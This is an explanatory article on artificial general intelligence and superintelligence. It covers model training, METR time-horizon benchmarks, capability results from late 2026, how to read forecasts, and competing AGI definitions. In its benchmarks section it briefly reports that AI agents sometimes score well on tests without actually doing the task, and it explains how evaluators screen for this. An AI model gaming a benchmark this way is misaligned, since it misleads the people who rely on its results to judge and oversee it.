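# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: what they mean, when they are expected, and why they prompted calls for governance

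## General-purpose AI systems and what they can do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AGI, and governments have begun to write rules for the systems already in use that might lead to it. These are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and programs that use the same technology to write software or prove theorems.

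### Models and how companies train them

In this field, a model is a very large mathematical function that takes in numbers representing, for example, text or an image, and produces other numbers. Its parameters, adjustable values that can run to hundreds of billions, determine how it turns input into output. Engineers start with random parameter values, run examples through the model, and measure how far its output is from the right one. A program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats this process an enormous number of times.

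Developers train a language model by splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and having the model predict each token from the ones before it. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, reduces the average error over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code.

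Training a model to predict the next token can teach it more than which words tend to appear together, because some tokens are very hard to predict without something that works like knowledge. Examples include the last line of an algebra problem and the next move in the written record of a chess game. Philosophers and computer scientists still argue over whether to call the result understanding. In practice, this single training goal improves the model at many tasks at once.

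A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations that show instructions being followed well, and then on comparisons, where people or other models pick the better of two answers and training makes that kind of answer more likely. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best where a computer can do the checking, as in coding and mathematics, which explains much of the unevenness in what current systems can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is less useful when success is hard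 to define exactly or the answer takes a long time to arrive, as in deciding what to research next.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need about ten thousand years to do that many. Later models have used far more compute.

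More compute allows for a bigger model, more training text or more practice problems. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Because the error is an average over every kind of text, a lower average tends to mean better predictions in subjects as different as chemistry, case law and Portuguese. A small drop can be the difference between a model that always fails at three-step arithmetic and one that usually gets it right. Better algorithms and better data also improve the results from a given amount of compute.

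### Narrow and general systems

For most of its history, AI meant programs that did one job. A chess program picks chess moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein will fold into from its sequence of amino acids. Both are extremely good at their jobs and can do nothing else. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request that can be written as text, and uses the same parameters to translate a contract, find a bug or explain a blood test. It may still be worse at chess than the chess program, but a program can be superhuman at one task without being any closer to AGI.

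Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She lists protein folding, chess and Go, machine translation, recommendation systems, photo matching and language models, and calls lumping them together part of a marketing pitch, since it suggests that one piece of technology does all of it. She is right that AlphaFold's success is no evidence about what a chatbot can do. Her objection is weaker when applied only to general-purpose models, because one such model can do many of the jobs on her list.

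### Agents and benchmarks

An agent is a model that works in a loop, whereas a plain chatbot answers and stops. Software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools such as a command line or a web browser, feeds the result of each action back to it, and lets it choose the next action until it finishes or reaches a set limit. For example, a coding agent told that a website's login page is broken can read the code, run it, look at the error, change a line and try again. The scaffold also affects how well a model performs. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, moved its tests to new software, it found that two of the five models it compared had done significantly better on the same tasks under the old setup (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

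A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare one system with another. Most benchmarks give a percentage of right answers. METR's gives an amount of human time instead, a measure that Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the agent on each task six times. Then it fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, which one can write as

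P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

People often misread this number. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

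Benchmarks also have ordinary flaws. Agents sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, so METR searches the runs for such cases and has people review the suspicious ones. The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for the same model, GPT-5, rose from 138 minutes to 214. As models improve, a benchmark can run short of tasks hard enough to measure them. The revised suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

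### Abilities in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for roughly six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Bernhard Riemann, who proposed the hypothesis in 1859, connected the irregular spacing of the prime numbers to what is now called the zeta function. The hypothesis states that every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part ½. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes the more than 160 years of failed attempts to prove it.

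The proof came as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of an argument follows from the steps before it. No person could read that much code in a reasonable time, but nobody had to, because Lean could check the steps. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted a day later, explains that volunteers isolated the statement in a short file and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the version experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several proof checkers in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied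 only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Results in physics the same month were less clear-cut. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist, supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. VentureBeat reports that Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Another physicist, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, used the same model to develop a quantum theory of gravity, which other physicists dispute. Lean can check a theory's derivation but not whether the theory describes nature.

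The second area of rapid progress is software and AI research. In 2025, Wijk and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish ones that take a person about a work week. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

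Success on everyday work is patchier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish its research tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work affected agents' success at least as much as its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of jobs that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model for its users.

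Models with a time horizon of a work week fail at more than half of three-hour office tasks, probably in large part because test tasks are tidier than real work. Test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The difference between test results and real work grows when more reliability is required. Using internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the author and investor Ramez Naam, whose figures Faisal reports, calculated the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time as about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The work-week figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of somebody's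 job an agent could take over today, although OpenAI's own success rates at least doubled in seven months.

The clearest remaining weakness is judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff scored the results and found none good enough. Faisal writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a grade of "borderline above the bar", and that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to tell how fast the gap is closing. OpenAI reported in September that people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

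### How to read a forecast

Forecasts of AGI usually spread probabilities over many years, but newspapers usually print a single year, which omits the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster is predicting when a town will open its new bridge. She gives a 10% chance that it opens by the end of 2027 (the 10th percentile), a 50% chance by the end of 2028 (the median) and a 90% chance by the end of 2034 (the 90th percentile). That leaves a 10% chance that the bridge opens after 2034 or never.

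"Expert predicts bridge in 2028" would be a bad headline for this forecast, because she thinks the bridge is as likely as not to still be closed at the end of 2028. Her average date would be later than her median of 2028, since her range covers one year from the 10th percentile to the median and six years after it. Forecasts for big projects are often skewed this way, because a project can slip by a decade but cannot finish before today.

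A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if some condition holds. Suppose she gives a 75% chance of a bridge by the end of 2028 if the council approves the money this spring, and 12.5% if it refuses. If she thinks approval is 60% likely, her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same even chance she started with. A colleague who accepted both conditional figures but thought approval unlikely would have a much later median, though they would disagree only about what the council will do. Forecasts about AI often carry similar conditions, for example that no war or new law interrupts the work, and people can easily drop the condition when they repeat the number.

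If the bridge opened in 2033, that would not prove her wrong, because she had allowed for it. A fair test would check many of her forecasts to see whether about one in ten of the things she gives a 10% chance happen.

Forecasts of quantities work the same way. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile around 15 and an 80th around 40. Seven weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the benchmark could not measure such a strong model well. November's figure of a work week, about 40 hours, is close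 to her 80th percentile, the level she gave roughly a one in five chance of being exceeded. However, METR got the November figure from a different set of tasks, and most of the human times in it are estimates.

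## What artificial general intelligence means

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is hard to use unless the forecaster defines AGI. People use the term in at least half a dozen ways, partly because two groups coined it separately for different purposes.

### From Gubrud to OpenAI's charter

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but almost nobody noticed it for years. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing, quotes his definition, which describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in nearly all "industrial or military operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

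A group of researchers reinvented the term in 2001 while planning a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. Building such machines had been the field's original aim, but by then "artificial intelligence" could also mean software as narrow as a spam filter. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), they rejected the title "Real AI", and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Then Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" on their mailing list and pointed out that AGI was easy to say. Around 2005, a stranger in an online discussion told them he had used the term in 1997, which they confirmed.

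*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 book. Under this definition, AGI systems have some understanding and control of themselves, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. The definition does not require a system to be as good as a person. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point", Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

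Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter put a similar idea into mathematics the same year. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments get the most weight. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The formula places all agents, including people, on one scale, with no special value at which an agent becomes "general".

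OpenAI's 2018 charter shifted the definition of AGI towards economic work, describing it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition no longer mentions learning and instead compares systems with people. Some later definitions use economic results alone. METR lists one that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits, reportedly agreed between OpenAI and Microsoft, and another that sets it at 10% annual growth in the world economy.

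### Definitions compared

Surveys of AI researchers use their own terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. An older survey defined HLMI much less strictly, as machines that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses both definitions of HLMI, so anyone comparing HLMI dates has to check which one applies.

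Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Sarma and colleagues suggest that FAOL takes longer because it requires deployment as well as capability. However, the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from how each question led respondents to picture the future.

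In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems on how many kinds of non-physical task they can do and how well they do them. A general system is "emerging" if it roughly matches an unskilled person, "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that the comparison with skilled people matters because employers who need translation hire translators, so beating a randomly chosen adult at translation is not very interesting. Morris and colleagues rated autonomy on a separate scale, since people can use a very capable system as a tool under close control.

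Among other definitions, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. METR uses the term AGI for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of reasoning, defines AGI by the ability to learn. One of the most demanding standards is top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI.

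| Definition | Whom the AI must match | On which tasks | At what cost | With how much autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | Nearly all industrial and military operations that need human intelligence | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | "Highly autonomous" |
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Less than the workers | Unaided |
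| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Less than the workers | Unaided |
| "Competent AGI", 2023 | The median skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Not stated | Rated separately |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR | Experts | The vast majority of non-physical work | Not stated | Enough for projects lasting months |
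| ARC Prize | Humans | Learning any skill a human can | As efficiently as a human | Not stated |
| TED-AI | The best human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Assumes adequate resources | Not stated |

Another OpenAI definition describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticises this definition by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Several definitions in the table are open to the same criticism.

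### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI may be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events. A capability exists once some system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use that capability widely, in products and at work. Social transformation begins when the capability measurably changes things like productivity, employment or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

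The gaps between these events can be long. American factories began to install electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. The gap may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might help speed up its own adoption.

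The event that matters depends on the decision. If a model can help somebody design a dangerous virus, the risk begins when the model exists, even if only a few hundred people can use it. A government planning to retrain workers can wait for evidence about jobs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that OpenAI's charter treats these events as one. In their view, whether an AI outperforms people at most work depends on the world as well as on the machine. For example, society will not let an AI run large experiments on people by itself, so it cannot do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. The definition can meet this objection if "outperform" means what a system could do if people let it, which is roughly how the surveys handle HLMI. Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is harder to answer.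 Nobody can reproduce the world's messier jobs in a laboratory, so nobody will know whether the system could do them until people have tried it.

### Four hard cases

A system that does most remote work as well as a professional might count as AGI even if it cannot learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a similar system, a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3 that can find any web page and run any code but gains new skills only when its developer retrains it. They think it would arguably be AGI, because many definitions require only that a system outperform people at a wide variety of tasks. Such a system might also meet METR's definition, if written notes can replace learning over a project that lasts months.

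The system probably would not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, even if it could do most remote work. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that jobs people can do entirely from home pay 46% of American wages, so most remote work is less than half of paid work, measured by wages. Morris and colleagues and ARC Prize rule the system out because it does not learn. An employer would notice that too, since giving an assistant the same correction on day 200 as on day one takes up a lot of somebody's time.

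Current AI is closer to a system that proves great theorems but fails at everyday judgement. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in the first four months. The definitions in the table that require broad competence would not count such a system as AGI.

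An AI that fails a test for AGI could still matter more than one that passes. For example, an AI that is brilliant at one kind of science might speed up discovery even if it couldn't run a shop. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology may appear before AGI under any definition. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind depend on specific abilities of this kind, so the companies can apply them without deciding whether a model is AGI.

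The third case is a system that can do everything a person can, at 1,000 times the cost. It would not count as HLMI or FAOL, because both require machines to be cheaper than workers, but it would meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. In RAND's terms, the capability would exist but would not be deployed, except for work where one more good answer is worth almost any price. The system might not stay this expensive for long. Its cost would match a person's after three years if it fell tenfold each year, or after about ten years if it halved each year.

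The cost of a person also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, which comes to about $12.78 per game attempted before bonuses. It spent $18,817 running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on part of the set. That would be $139 a game if Astra had played all 135, so the actual figure is higher, and Astra cost at least 11 times as much as a human player. The foundation also estimated the cost of the electricity a brain would use, at 0.067 cents a game, which makes Astra over 200,000 times as expensive. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the fee pays mostly for a person's time, and the electricity leaves out everything else that keeps a person alive.

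Finally, a company might put many narrow programs behind one chat window, with software that passes each request to the right program. The user would see one system that plays chess, translates and predicts protein shapes. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, including any built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, and because the human brain has specialised parts too. They admit that this has the awkward result of making the same model count as more intelligent when it is given tools, as if picking up a calculator made a person cleverer.

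Whether the bundle is general depends on how it handles a request that fits none of its programs. If it can't handle the request, it fails the 2007 book's requirement to learn new problems, however many programs it has. If it can write the missing program, as current coding agents often can, the number of parts matters much less. But the parts must belong to one system. For example, GPT-6 Astra should not be credited with finding OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the proof came from an unreleased model, and that Astra formalised and verified it.

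### Scoring ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace these arguments with a numerical score. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most modern intelligence tests draw on this theory. They took ten broad abilities from it, gave each 10% of the total score, and divided each into narrower skills with example tasks. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and one memory-storage task is to recall the gist of a story later. Only a system that passes everything, and so scores 100%, counts as AGI.

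| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

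The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which fits the common experience of a chatbot that solves a hard problem but retains nothing from the conversation the next day.

Adding up the scores hides this kind of gap. A system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing for memory storage would get 90%, which would make it seem close to artificial general intelligence. Some people have had roughly this profile. Henry Molaison, known in textbooks as H.M., lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life.

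Other ways of combining the scores would penalize the gap more. If each ability is scored from 0 to 1, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of all ten scores) is zero when any score is zero. Low scores above zero reduce it much less, so nine perfect scores and a memory score of 0.1 still give 79%. Taking the lowest score gives 10%, but then improving any other ability would not raise the result. The right formula depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which varies from job to job. Equal weights have a similar problem because they count reaction time and typing speed as much as reasoning.

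Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by reserving "AGI" for a score of 100%. They also say that their score measures human-level thinking and does not predict how much work AI will automate. The total can mislead when people treat it as a measure of progress toward AGI. It rose from 27% to 57% in about two years, but the remaining points may be harder to gain, and the ten missing for memory may require a different kind of system. Todd suspects that even 100% would not be enough, because some abilities are hard to test.

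### Comparing systems with people

Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, developed their framework at Google DeepMind. They also name ten faculties but do not calculate a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

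Their procedure tests a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are kept private so that no model can train on them, and outsiders check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people, which should represent adults with at least a secondary education, does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The system's percentile for each faculty is the share of people it beats, and the ten percentiles make up its profile. Molaison's problem would show up in such a profile as a very low score for memory.

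A system that beats the median on all ten faculties would, in their view, probably do well in many real-world settings. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, but certainly well under half. The top profile they discuss, the 99th percentile on all ten, would probably exclude nearly everyone alive.

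A bigger limitation of the framework is that its profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have been trained on the answers. The missing tests include some that would help most to settle whether current systems are AGI.

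### Whether AGI has already arrived

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether this was an official announcement, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission, or a spiritual concept. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

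Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had made the claim years earlier and argued for it more fully. They wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *AGI is Here*, an online essay, makes a similar argument, based on the term's history as the opposite of narrow AI. This reading of the term fits the 2007 book fairly well, and it also fits *Levels of AGI*, which classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI". That level means roughly matching an unskilled person, however, which is rarely what people mean when they say that AGI has arrived.

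In 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 games showed a large gap between people and AI models. Each game puts the player in an unfamiliar setting without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. About 500 members of the public played the games, and people can solve all of them. Models did very poorly at first. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 a few weeks after the two models came out that spring.

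Astra then scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses histories that get too long. The difference was largest at the "low" reasoning effort setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, also with the adapter.

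The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports only the lower score. That seems too strict, because the adapter contains no hints about the games, and a human player also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard setup is more like playing with amnesia and a notepad. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with that setup. And if a system's score depends this much on how its software handles memory, memory is still a weakness.

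Either way, Astra learned quickly. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human median includes only people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and wrote that it had been wrong about frontier models. It added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

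Sceptics point to what Astra still lacks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet. The ARC-AGI-3 result only partly addresses this objection, because Astra needed little experience of each new game but had already been through an enormous amount of training. Goertzel, who uses Astra in his own work, finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

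Early in 2026, Todd made a more specific list. He thought AI was worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with someone trying to cheat it, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Parts of this list were soon out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, and by November METR had found that Astra could finish some tasks that take a person a week. There is no comparable result for learning over months.

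Two founders of DeepMind have suggested tests for AGI from opposite ends of the human range. Legg's is "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people typically can. Such a system need not do anything remarkable, but it must manage what ordinary people find easy. Current systems do not meet this standard because they still fail at some easy tasks, such as paying the shop's rent, and their skill at mathematics does not make up for that. Legg treats minimal AGI as still to come, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

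Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would call a system AGI only if it had the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This differs from proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture Riemann had already stated, because Einstein had to decide that gravity needed a new theory and what kind of theory it should be.

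The test is an odd threshold for AGI, since practically every human being would fail it. A pass would be very strong evidence of originality, but a system could fail and still be able to do what most people do. The test would also be hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a system might fail only because it had too little to read, and a single later document left in the training data by mistake could reveal the answer.

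On the evidence of late 2026, these systems are general in the sense that Goertzel and Legg originally cared about, or close enough that the remaining argument is about learning. They do not meet the definitions based on work. Agents still fail more than half of three-hour office tasks, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most valuable work, and even harder to reconcile with HLMI's "every task". They probably also fall short of "competent AGI", which includes the ability to learn new skills. Brockman could therefore be right under the 2007 meaning of AGI, but not under the definition in OpenAI's charter.

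### Whether the concept is coherent

Some people conclude that the term is no longer worth using. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas that looks like a single point from far away. The differences between these ideas did not matter when every existing program was narrow, but the best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Toner does not object to fuzzy words in general, such as "love" and "justice", but she thinks a word fails when one person uses it for a chatbot with tools and another for a machine that could run civilisation alone.

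AI has improved very unevenly, so it may meet the various definitions of artificial general intelligence years apart. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, it would have met them all at about the same time, and the differences between them might not have mattered.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil and argue that no definition of AGI can do what people want. If a definition refers to a system's effects on the world, nobody can apply it until long after the system's release. One that refers to humanlike inner workings is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how to observe them. Test scores are easy to observe, but if a definition relies on them, developers build systems that do well on the tests and not necessarily at anything else. Johnson describes AGI as "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Sam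 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although the company's charter is about building it.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied that a vague destination looks vaguer as one nears it. A driver two hundred miles from Chicago can say "we're going to Chicago" without confusing anyone. In the outer suburbs, the passengers can reasonably disagree about whether they have arrived, even though they are much closer to the city. A more precise city limit would settle the argument but tell them little about the place. On this view, the disagreements of 2026 are what one would expect if AI were approaching human ability in an unusual way, and they are not evidence that the destination never existed.

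Irving's point is a better reply to the charge of incoherence than to Toner's complaint, which is about communication. She would accept that AI is getting closer to something important, but she worries that decision-makers will misunderstand each other. There is some evidence that they do. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises RAND ran in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

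A vague term like AGI is good enough for describing a direction, but it works badly as a trigger for something that has to happen on the day a condition is met. Toner recommends that triggers name the particular change that matters, such as AI that carries out all AI research by itself, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with consequences that depended on the arrival of AGI. Huxiu reports that they have replaced that trigger with a fixed term.

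## What superintelligence means

Definitions of superintelligence depend less than definitions of AGI on which people the system is compared with, because a system far better than the best human experts is also far better than a median adult. The harder questions are in how many fields the system must surpass experts, and by how much.

In an early description of superintelligence, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

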